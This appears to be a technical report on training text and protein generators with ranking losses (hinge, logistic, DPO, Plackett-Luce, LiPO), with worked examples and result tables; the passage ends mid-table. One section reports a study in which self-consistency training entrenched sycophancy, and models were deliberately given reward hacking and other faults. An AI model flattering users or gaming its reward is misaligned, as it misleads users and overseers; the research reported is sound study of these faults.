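The trained rewriter, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, helped most when the system pooled documents from the original question and two rewrites and then reranked them. In that setup, it raised the share of correct answers from 51.50% without rewriting to 52.86% on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, and from 43.21% to 46.79% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. A rewriter trained only to imitate a larger model's rewrites already reached 51.94% and 45.84%, so the reranker's feedback added about one percentage point on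 each dataset.

A language model can also rank candidates. In the GPTRank method, a prompt lists several summaries and the model returns a ranking with a short explanation. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) had the model rank the same summaries five times. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the five rankings scored 96.4 when the summaries always appeared in the same order. Agreement fell to 3.0 when the summaries were shuffled, so much of the apparent consistency had come from the order of the list.

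Their alternative gives the language model a smaller job. It splits every summary into single facts, and a clustering algorithm groups the facts that mean the same. Each fact then counts for as much as the size of its group, and the score of a summary $s$ is

$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|s|}}\sum_{u \in s} |C(u)|,$$

where $C(u)$ is the group of fact $u$ and $|s|$ the number of tokens. A 16-token summary with three facts from groups of 7, 5 and 3 scores 15/4, or 3.75. A nine-token summary with one fact from a group of 2 scores 0.67. Repeated rankings agreed at 84.6, and the order of the summaries no longer matters.

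Wang and colleagues used these rankings to train a small summariser with BRIO. The candidates came from nine large language models, so the generator learned from outputs it had not written. On CNN/DailyMail, the summariser reached 44.8 on ROUGE-1, compared with 43.8 for GPTRank and 43.2 for ranking by ROUGE. However, maximum-likelihood training on the large models' summaries, with no ranking, also reached 43.8 and did better on BLEURT, a neural measure of similarity in meaning (53.3 against 51.7). There is stronger evidence that training with content units works better than training with GPTRank. On 30 XSum articles, human raters preferred the summariser trained with content units in 40% of comparisons and the one trained with GPTRank in 20%, and called the rest ties.

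The content-unit score doesn't use the article. A fact counts as important if it appears in many models' outputs, so a mistake that many models share also gains weight.

### Laboratory measurements

For some outputs, a physical quantity such as energy can replace human judgment as the score. In inverse folding, a generator receives a protein's three-dimensional backbone and proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into it. Many sequences may fit, and those with lower energy are usually more stable.

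Rong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EnerBridge-DPO*, trained such a generator with a form of DPO. Their pairs came from two collections of laboratory measurements on mutated proteins. From BindingGym, they took the best and worst 10% of each protein's mutants and paired them at random. From SKEMPI, they took the top and bottom 30% by binding energy. A second loss trained the generator to predict the measured energy differences.

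They then designed sequences for 26 protein complexes and estimated the energies with three computational methods. Lower is better:

| Generator | FoldX | Rosetta | BA-Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 163.58 | 2697.03 | 112.32 |
| Bridge-IF | 163.02 | 2807.27 | 83.65 |
| EnerBridge-DPO | 130.03 | 2780.20 | 77.46 |

The closest comparison is Bridge-IF, which uses the same kind of generator without the energy training. EnerBridge-DPO did better than Bridge-IF on all three estimates and recovered natural sequences about equally well (60.91% of amino acids against 60.56%), but the older ProteinMPNN still did better than EnerBridge-DPO on the Rosetta estimate. The estimates also varied widely between proteins, and they can't replace making the designs and measuring them.

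A laboratory can't test thousands of new candidates during training. A program such as FoldX could score them instead, but the generator would then learn the program's approximations along with the physics.

### The generator as its own scorer

The easiest scorer to obtain is the generator itself. A language model can complete "A poodle is a kind of", and it can also answer yes or no when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. Its completions and its answers often disagree. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, gave "fruit" as its most likely completion of a sentence about olives, yet answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

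The main method trains the yes-or-no answers to follow the completions. The reverse direction is self-scoring in this report's sense, because the probability of "yes" ranks the answers and a ranking loss trains the completions to match that ranking. Its pairs can combine answers to different questions, which is unusual. The table shows the effect on Gemma-2-2B. Agreement is the correlation between the two sets of scores, measured on correct answers only. The last two columns show how highly the model ranked those answers when completing the sentence (100 would mean always first).

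| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories ("a poodle is a …") | 54.8 | 73.2 | 19.4 | 43.1 |
| Trivia questions | 19.4 | 29.9 | 52.8 | 17.0 |

Training the model on its own yes-or-no judgements improved its generation on categories. On trivia, its completion and yes-or-no scores also moved closer together, but the correct answers ranked much lower than before. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the yes-or-no probabilities are less well calibrated than the completion probabilities. If so, self-scoring trains the model to adjust its completion probabilities to match a less reliable signal.

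A model with a bad habit may also favour that habit when it scores its own answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this for consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to agree with itself. In one method, the model writes three answers and trains on the one with the highest average log-probability. In another, it grades its own answer from 0 to 5 and trains on the grade and answer together. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven such methods, for a total of 602 runs.

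| Fault | Runs in which it became less frequent |
|---|---|
| Broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on spurious cues | 50% |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 25% |

Sycophancy usually grew. The proposed explanation is that sycophantic answers follow much the same template every time, whereas reward hacking takes many forms, so agreement between samples reinforces sycophancy and tends to reduce reward hacking.

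Several conditions limit the finding. The faults were artificial, and the models had them before consistency training began. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed (−0.2) in the instruction-tuned versions. None of the seven methods used a ranking loss.

The effect of selection still matters for training by rank. When Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most likely answers, without scoring or selection, reward hacking again became less frequent but sycophancy did not grow. Sycophancy grew again when an outside reward model was used to choose among answers, so using an external scorer does not guarantee that this problem will be avoided.

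They also prove that if higher-scoring candidates show a fault more often, picking the highest-scoring candidate makes the fault more frequent, and that this effect grows with the number of candidates. One can check for this before training by sorting candidates into score bands and counting how often the fault occurs in each. In their data, the bands mostly differed by less than ten percentage points, too little to explain the changes they saw. They attribute most of those changes to training on text that the consistency methods had produced, regardless of which candidate won.

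### How much human judgement remains

Mao and colleagues describe their method as "free of annotations". Like similar phrases, this is true only of the generator's own candidates. The scorers differ in where people had a part:

| Scorer | Where human judgement entered | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Reference outputs | Correct paraphrases; small changes that make a sentence false |
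| Hidden-state similarity | Reference outputs | Good answers unlike the reference |
| Public reranker | Probably relevance labels in its training data | Whether a relevant document is true |
| Language model that ranks | A written prompt, and preference data behind the model | Nothing by design, but the order of the list sways it |
| Content-unit count | A prompt with one worked example, and the data behind the model | The source article |
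| Laboratory energy | Choice of proteins and assays; no preferences | Everything the assay does not measure |
| The generator itself | Its training text, and any later instruction tuning | Errors it makes both when answering and when checking |

"No human labels" is most accurate when the generator is a base model that judges itself, but that isn't an advantage, because nothing outside the model can correct it. The protein data contain no opinions either, but each measurement is still a label, and an expensive one. The other scorers depend on older labels, which people often made for another purpose and which may not suit the new task. For example, a reranker that learned relevance from web searches may rank results poorly for legal queries.

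### Ties, noise and narrow gaps

Scores still have to be turned into pairs or an ordered list, and the simplest difficulty is ties. Zhao and colleagues pair two candidates only if one scores strictly higher, so ties contribute nothing. This matters most for coarse scorers. If every program in a set passes all the tests, or none passes any, the set yields no pairs. A method that sorts the full list has to break ties, and breaking them arbitrarily trains the generator on a difference that isn't in the scores.

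Noise is harder to notice, because a wrong order looks just like a right one. Suppose a scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two candidates whose true scores differ by 0.3 will come out in the wrong order about 2% of the time, but if they differ by only 0.05, this rises to 36%. Averaging several scores for each candidate reduces these errors but takes more scoring runs, and it does not remove a consistent bias such as a preference for whichever summary comes first.

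The usual remedy is to drop pairs whose scores are close, as Hopkins and May did in 2011. Rong and colleagues get the same effect by pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. Rodriguez and colleagues also require a minimum score gap, and in early tests of their main method, removing this requirement lowered both agreement and accuracy.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how the score gap between paired responses affects DPO. They divided UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by language models, into three parts by gap size and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Results worsened as the gaps narrowed. But about half of the dataset's pairs have a gap below one point, so a strict filter can discard much of the data.

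Pang and colleagues therefore keep the close pairs but use them differently. Where the gap is at least 0.5, they apply DPO. For the other 7,387 pairs, out of about 61,000, they ignore the lower-rated response and train on the higher-rated one by maximum likelihood. They report better results than with DPO alone on three benchmarks that use language models as judges. This makes sense if both responses in a close pair are good, because the higher-rated one is then worth imitating even if the scorer got the order wrong. If both are bad, maximum likelihood teaches the generator to imitate a bad answer, which comparing the two would not directly do.

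## How a pairwise ranking loss moves probability

Once a method has sorted the candidates into pairs, its loss determines how strongly each pair affects the generator's training and when that effect stops. The loss is computed from $f(y)$, the generator's log-likelihood of the output $y$, which some methods divide by a power of the length. The two most common pairwise losses, hinge and logistic, depend only on the gap $f(y^+) - f(y^-)$ between the better candidate $y^+$ and the worse candidate $y^-$. The gradient of a hinge loss is zero once the gap is wide enough, whereas the gradient of a logistic loss shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

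### The hinge loss and its margins

The hinge loss for one pair is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; f(y^-) - f(y^+) + m\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the better candidate has to lead. While the lead is smaller than $m$, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(y^+)} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(y^-)} = +1.$$

Training therefore raises $f(y^+)$ and lowers $f(y^-)$, and the loss's derivatives with respect to the two scores have equal magnitude. That magnitude is the same whether the pair is badly misordered or just short of the margin. Both derivatives become zero once $f(y^+)$ exceeds $f(y^-)$ by more than $m$.

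Methods differ mainly in how they set $m$. For SLiC, Zhao and colleagues tested a "rank" loss with the same margin for every pair and a "margin" loss in which the margin grows with the difference in score, $m = \beta\,(s(y^+) - s(y^-))$. BRIO instead uses positions in the sorted list. If the better candidate is at position $i$ and the worse one at position $j$, the margin is $(j-i)\lambda$. With 16 candidates, each must lead the next by at least $\lambda$, and the best must lead the worst by at least $15\lambda$.

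Take three new candidates, A, B and C, which the scorer has given 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The generator's values of $f$ are −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5, so it wrongly ranks B above A. With λ = 0.1, BRIO's loss has three terms:

- A over B: −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 0.3
- A over C: −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.1, which counts as 0
- B over C: −1.5 + 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.4, which counts as 0

Only the first pair has a gradient. It pushes A up and B down, and leaves C unchanged. If A and B moved by equal amounts, they would stop at −1.05 and −1.15, where A leads B by exactly 0.1 and both are still far enough ahead of C.

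Now change B's score from 0.6 to 0.89. A and B are almost equally good, but the order is the same, so BRIO's margins, losses and gradients all stay the same. SLiC's score-dependent margin does respond. The table shows both losses, with β set to 1 for illustration:

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO, B scores 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +1, −1, 0 |
| BRIO, B scores 0.89 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +1, −1, 0 |
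| Score-dependent, B scores 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | +2, −1, −1 |
| Score-dependent, B scores 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.19 | +2, 0, −2 |

Because the loss ignores the size of the gap, the scorer only has to put candidates in the right order, and its scale doesn't have to mean anything. But the loss also treats a difference of 0.01, which may be noise, the same as a difference of 0.3. Sul and Choi (2023), in *Balancing Lexical and Semantic Quality in Abstractive Summarization*, object that BRIO even assigns different margins to candidates with equal ROUGE scores, because sorting gives them different positions. They use a score-dependent margin, but to train a separate network that selects among finished summaries, so we can't infer from their results how the margin would affect a generator.

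### The logistic loss

The logistic loss replaces the sharp corner of the hinge with a smooth curve:

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big), \qquad \Delta = f(y^+) - f(y^-).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is $-1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. Its magnitude is close to 1 when the pair is badly misordered, 0.5 when the two candidates are level, 0.12 when the better one leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. The magnitude approaches zero as the lead grows but never reaches it.

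| Pair | Gap | Logistic loss | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| A over C | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

All three candidates now move, with total pushes of +0.98 for A, −0.17 for B and −0.80 for C. The generator's only ranking mistake is between A and B, yet the loss pushes C down almost five times as hard as B. This is because B loses to A but beats C, so its two pushes nearly cancel, while C loses both comparisons.

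The effect of the logistic loss depends on the scale of $f$. Per-token averages often differ by a few tenths. Over that range the loss is almost a straight line, so the push is about the same whether a pair is ordered correctly or not. Sums over a long response can differ by tens, which would make the push nearly 1 or nearly 0. Methods that use sums therefore multiply the difference by a small constant first.

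### Which words gain and which lose

The loss changes $f$ by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every possible token, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The derivative of $\log p_k$, the log-probability of token $k$, is $1 - p_k$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to that of any other token $j$. When $p_k$ is already close to one, all of these derivatives are close to zero, so the token's probability hardly changes.

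Suppose two candidates of the same length begin with "The council will", and the better one continues with "close" and the worse one with "demolish". Over the three shared words, the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the fourth word, the terms in $p_j$ also cancel, which leaves a push of +1 on the logit of "close" and −1 on the logit of "demolish". As in the previous section, the generator starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "close", 0.3 for "shut" and 0.2 for "demolish". If training changes the two logits by 0.5 each, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. "Shut" is as correct as "close" and occurs in neither candidate, but it loses a fifth of its probability because the three must sum to one.

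After the fourth word, the two candidates have different beginnings, so the loss's effects on their word probabilities no longer cancel. If the worse candidate continues with "the bridge in March", the loss lowers the probability of "in March" after that beginning, although the date is right. The scorer gives the whole candidate a single score, which doesn't show which words are wrong. Over many inputs, the effects roughly average out for words that appear equally often in better and worse candidates, while the loss repeatedly lowers the probability of words that go with low scores.

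These are the directions in which the loss pushes each candidate's probability, not the exact changes. Because outputs share parameters, a real update also changes the probability of candidates that the loss does not push directly, such as C in the hinge example.

### DPO: the log-ratio in place of the log-likelihood

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the logistic loss but measured each candidate's likelihood against a reference model. They started from the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to find the generator $p$ that maximises

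$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the generator's own outputs, which grows as the generator moves away from the reference model. The constant β sets the price of moving away. The best possible generator for this objective has a known form:

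$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It is the reference model with every output reweighted by its reward. An output whose reward is higher than another's by β becomes $e$ times more likely relative to it. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible output, so the formula can't be used directly. Solving for the reward gives

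$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^{*}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$ as $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both candidates have the same input, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. Fitting the generator to observed comparisons by maximum likelihood then means minimising

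$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the logistic loss from before with $f$ replaced by β times the log-ratio. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the difference inside the brackets, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\hat{\Delta})\,\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big).$$

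The weight $\sigma(-\hat{\Delta})$ shrinks the gradient as $\hat{\Delta}$ grows. If the weight were constant, the loss would have no minimum, because the log-likelihood of the worse response can fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the generator degenerate.

The reference model changes what counts as an error. If the three values of $f$ in the example are log-likelihoods and the reference is the generator as it stands, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5, whether its order is right or wrong. The pushes add up to +β for A, 0 for B and −β for C, so DPO's first step doesn't push B, the candidate that the generator overrates. If A later gains 0.1 on B, the log-ratios rank A above B while the likelihoods still rank B above A.

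*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) describes this problem as a badly chosen margin. DPO is equivalent to a logistic loss on $\beta\Delta - \gamma$, where γ is β times the reference model's own gap. In the example, γ is −0.2β for A over B, 0.3β for A over C and 0.5β for B over C, so the misordered pair gets the easiest target and the pair with the widest correct lead gets the hardest. They argue that DPO therefore puts gradient on pairs that are already ordered correctly and too little on misordered ones. SimPO, a variant with no reference model, averages log-probabilities per token and uses one positive margin for all pairs. This gives misordered pairs enough gradient but still puts gradient on correctly ordered ones. Their method gives correctly ordered pairs a margin of zero and misordered pairs a larger one, and they report more accurate ranking and better downstream results.

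That criticism rests on the assumption that raw likelihoods should follow the scorer's order, but DPO was never quite designed to make them do so. A long response has a low likelihood under both models, so using the log-ratio between them removes much of the length penalty found in plain sums of log-probabilities.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, separated the effect of the log-ratio from that of the loss's shape. They trained a generator of 770 million parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and on assistant dialogues. For each input they drew 64 responses, kept eight by a procedure that favours high scores, and had an 11-billion-parameter reward model label the pairs. The figures are win rates in per cent against existing target answers, according to that reward model and to a separate language model acting as judge:

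| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, judge | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on log-likelihoods | 93.36 | 69.26 | 82.21 | 32.56 |
| Hinge on log-ratios | 92.80 | 70.84 | 84.44 | 38.58 |
| Logistic on log-ratios (DPO's loss) | 92.37 | 71.86 | 86.94 | 40.98 |

Switching from log-likelihoods to log-ratios improved the judge's scores more than switching from hinge to logistic loss. On summaries, the hinge loss without a reference model did best when scored by the reward model that had labelled its pairs and worst when scored by the judge. Human raters compared only the two losses with log-ratios and had no clear preference. The experiments multiplied the gap between the two responses by 0.05, so the hinge loss kept widening the gap until the better response led by 20.

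### Letting a scorer label DPO's pairs

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO with human preferences, but a scorer can also supply the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual on-policy procedure, online DPO, which pairs the responses with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses a judge to label the pairs instead.

Pairing only the highest- and lowest-scored responses can miss the error that matters. In the example, the pair would be A and C, which the generator already orders correctly, and B would not affect the update. A's probability may still rise above B's, but the loss doesn't require it. Changing B's score to 0.89 would also make no difference, because DPO uses only the order of two responses and not how much better one is, as *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out.

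Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compared scorer labels with human ones, using DPO's loss throughout. They trained one generator on existing pairs labelled by people, and another on responses from its own starting model, labelled by the reward model. The judge rated the second higher, by 69.02% to 67.72% on summaries and by 39.56% to 24.01% on dialogue. A third generator, trained on the responses that the selection procedure kept, did best on both tasks.

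The human raters agreed with the judge on dialogue but not on summaries. Shown one summary from each generator, they chose the one trained on human labels 21% of the time, the one trained on ordinary scored responses 10%, and the one trained on selected responses 48%. The last two generators may have split the vote because they were similar, but the one trained on ordinary scored responses also had a slightly lower average rating than the one trained on human labels (3.74 against 3.84 out of 5). Replacing human labels with a scorer's labels was therefore not enough to improve the summaries.

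### What the hinge loss achieved in summarisation

BRIO was an influential early test of a ranking loss on a large pretrained summariser. Liu and colleagues added the hinge loss with rank-dependent margins to ordinary maximum-likelihood training, because the maximum-likelihood term keeps the model able to generate text. They produced candidate summaries with diverse beam search and ranked them by ROUGE.

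"BRIO: Bringing Order to Abstractive Summarization" reports how often a generator gave a higher likelihood to the better of two candidate summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, BART did so for 54.80% of pairs and BRIO for 79.63%, where guessing would give 50%. The ROUGE-1 score of the generated summaries rose from 44.29 with BART to 47.78 with BRIO. This was a large gain in 2022, though both models are very small by 2026 standards.

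The 79.63% figure is for the easiest comparison, between the best and worst candidates for each article. Over sets of 16 candidates, the average rank correlation between likelihood and ROUGE rose from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. The generator's ordering of a whole set therefore still only weakly matched the ROUGE ordering, although it had learned to distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

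Wider beam searches give better evidence that the ordering improved. Keeping 100 partial summaries at a time instead of four lowered BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 42.79, because the search found outputs that were more probable but worse. The same change raised BRIO's score from 47.78 to 48.23. The ordering took little data to learn, since training on only 100 articles already brought ROUGE-1 to 45.81.

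All these results rely on ROUGE to order the training candidates, to determine which pairs count as correct and to score the final summaries. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured BERTScore, which rose from 27.38 to 32.11 although training had used ROUGE. When they trained on BERTScore's order instead, ROUGE-1 reached 47.53. They conclude that the improvement doesn't come from exploiting the weaknesses of one metric. This is reasonable, but a false summary that resembles the reference can still score well on both metrics.

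Zhao and colleagues then compared four losses on the same four summarisation datasets. The gains are in average ROUGE, relative to the generator before ranking training:

| Loss | What it trains for | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Better candidate leads by a fixed margin | 4.27% |
| Margin | Lead proportional to the difference in score | 3.63% |
| List rank (BRIO's) | Lead proportional to the difference in rank | 3.49% |
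| Expected reward | Higher average score within the set | 3.47% |

The rank loss, the simplest of the four, performed best overall even though it uses the least information. Zhao and colleagues infer that the relative order of the candidates matters more than their absolute scores. The evidence is thin, because the differences are small and not consistent across datasets. On RedditTIFU, a set of Reddit posts, the rank loss had the lowest ROUGE-1 (30.34, against 30.84 to 30.99 for the others). All four losses achieved at least four fifths of the best gain, so having any comparison between candidates seems to matter more than its exact form.

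### Ranking losses compared with reinforcement learning

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, brought the hinge loss to chat models as a simpler alternative to PPO. They dropped the margin because tuning it took time and they had good results without it. The loss for a pair therefore reaches zero as soon as the better response has the same average log-probability per token as the worse one. In the running example, the loss would be 0.2 for A over B and zero for the other two pairs. The method also adds maximum-likelihood training on the highest-scoring response.

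They trained seven-billion-parameter models on a dialogue dataset with six responses per prompt, four from the model itself and two from the dataset. PPO and RRHF used the same reward model, whose average scores are below. Higher is better, and the zero point has no meaning:

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
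| Alpaca fine-tuned on preferred responses | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

Starting from Alpaca, RRHF scored −0.96 with nucleus sampling instead of diverse beam search. Human raters found the Alpaca models trained with RRHF (using diverse beam search) and PPO about equal, preferring RRHF 27 times and PPO 25 times, with 48 ties. Training on only the best response, without the ranking loss, gave a score of −1.14, compared with −1.03 for the full method with the same beam-search candidates, so most of the gain came from the comparisons.

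RRHF's larger advantage on LLaMA is doubtful. RRHF raised the perplexity of LLaMA's outputs from 21 to 67, which means that another language model assigned them much lower probability. PPO raised it only to 43. The PPO settings also came from a different model, and better tuning might have improved PPO's results. RRHF's clearest benefit was that it keeps only one or two models in memory during training, while PPO keeps four.

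RRHF mostly drew its candidates before training, while PPO draws them throughout, so the comparison mixes the choice of loss with the freshness of the data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the freshness separately. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from the starting model, from a copy of the generator updated every few steps, or from the current generator, and compared the results with GRPO on fresh responses. For mathematics the scorer was a program that checked answers, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. For general instructions a reward model picked the best and the worst response. The figures are accuracy on Math500 and scores from language-model judges on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

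| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed responses | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, current generator | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, current generator | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses mattered much more than choosing between DPO and GRPO. In mathematics, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error, and on general instructions each scored higher on one of the tests. Updating every 100 steps was enough in mathematics, where it gave 58.9%, but was too unstable for general instructions. The study covers only one eight-billion-parameter model, so the relative effects may differ at larger scales.

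Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct solution in each set of responses with every incorrect one, instead of using one random pair, and they tried adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither change made a substantial difference. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the exact form of the comparison has little effect.

Theoretical work helps explain why the results are so close. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a reinforcement-learning method for groups of responses. When the group has only two responses, the method has the same logistic form as DPO. It still differs from DPO in that it draws fresh responses, stays close to the generator's previous version instead of a frozen reference, and uses the sizes of the rewards. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that online DPO can be exactly equivalent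 to repeatedly refitting a reward model to all the comparisons so far and then optimising the generator for it. The proof requires exact optimisation at every step, which no real training run achieves.

Lanchantin and colleagues note that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) likewise says it is unclear how the loss, ranking accuracy and the rate at which people or judges prefer the outputs are related.

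Ranking can clearly outperform methods that try one option at a time when the scores of all the options are already known. *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) concerns a system that chooses one explanation from a fixed menu. PPO and GRPO tried one option per training case, while DPO compared many pairs from the same case and so learned more from the data. DPO performed best, and its results varied less between runs than those of any other reinforcement-learning variant in the study. The result is weak evidence about open-ended text, where nobody has the scores of all the possible outputs.

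The remaining argument for ranking is that it takes less computation, because it can use a fixed set of candidates. *BiasGRPO* (2026) adds that a fixed set makes DPO less prone to instability and reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues' ordinary runs took four to six hours on eight GPUs, plus about as long to generate the candidates. Drawing new candidates during training took about 30 hours. Refreshing the candidates periodically lets separate machines generate the next batch while training continues. *AuraSE* (2026), a system for cleaning up noisy speech recordings, trains on pairs from a store of its own recent outputs and refreshes the store at intervals, whereas GRPO would have to generate and score new audio at every step.

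## Ranking whole lists and using the size of score gaps

When a scorer has ranked a whole set of candidates, a pairwise loss compares them two at a time, while a listwise loss uses the whole set at once. Some listwise losses need only the order of the candidates, and others also use the gaps between their scores.

### Choosing the best, then the next

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best candidate from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to $e^{f(y)}$. If the scorer has sorted $K$ candidates from $y_1$ (best) to $y_K$ (worst), the probability of that order is

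$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{f(y_k)}}{\sum_{j \ge k} e^{f(y_j)}}.$$

Take the three candidates from the previous section, which the scorer ranks A, B, C and for which the generator's values of $f$ are −1.2, −1.0 and −1.5:

- A from all three: 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.368 + 0.223) = 0.338
- B from B and C: 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.223) = 0.622
- C from C alone: 1

The product is 0.210. The generator's own favourite order, B, A, C, has a probability of 0.237.

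Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, turned this into a training method called PRO, which contrasts each candidate with all those ranked below it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability above. In this example, the choice of A adds 1.09 and the choice of B adds 0.47, for a total of 1.56. With only two candidates, the PRO loss is the same as the logistic loss.

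The gradient pushes A up by 0.66, B down by 0.03 and C down by 0.63. B hardly moves because the choice of A pushes it down by 0.41 and the choice of B over C pushes it back up by 0.38. The logistic loss on all three pairs gave a similar pattern (+0.98, −0.17 and −0.80), so the two losses probably won't produce very different generators.

The series of choices can also stop early. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes losses that rank only the best $k$ candidates and leave the rest unsorted. This seems sensible when a scorer can identify good outputs but grades bad ones almost at random. The paper also proposes a loss based on a different ranking model, Mallows-RMJ. This loss is in effect a smoothed count of the candidates that the generator ranks above the best one. Even a badly misordered pair adds at most one to the count, which limits the damage from a single wrong label.

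### Weighting pairs by what a swap would cost

Plackett-Luce uses no score sizes. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, point out that it treats the scores (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) as the same list. Their alternative, LiPO-λ, comes from research on search engines, where mistakes on the first page matter more than mistakes on the tenth. It keeps the logistic loss for each pair but multiplies it by

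$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|, \qquad G_i = 2^{s_i} - 1.$$

Here $s_i$ is the candidate's score, between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is its position in the generator's *current* ranking. The weight is how much discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of ranking quality, would change if the two candidates swapped places. It is large when the scores are far apart and one of the candidates is near the top.

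In the example, the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the generator ranks B first, A second and C third. The weights are:

| Pair | B scores 0.6 | B scores 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| A over C | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B over C | 0.26 | 0.51 |

If B is almost as good as A, putting them in the wrong order adds little to the loss. B over C has the largest weight, even though the generator already orders that pair correctly, because swapping them would put the worst candidate first. The weight measures how much swapping a pair would change the quality of the ranking, and it multiplies a logistic loss that depends on whether the generator has the order right.

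Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on the same two tasks (Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues), and with models of the same sizes, as the study of hinge and logistic losses in the previous section. The generator wrote eight responses per prompt, the reward model compared every pair of them, and each response's score was its average probability of winning. All the losses used log-ratios to a reference model for $f$. The figures below are win rates in per cent against existing target answers, for five of the seven:

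| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, judge | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
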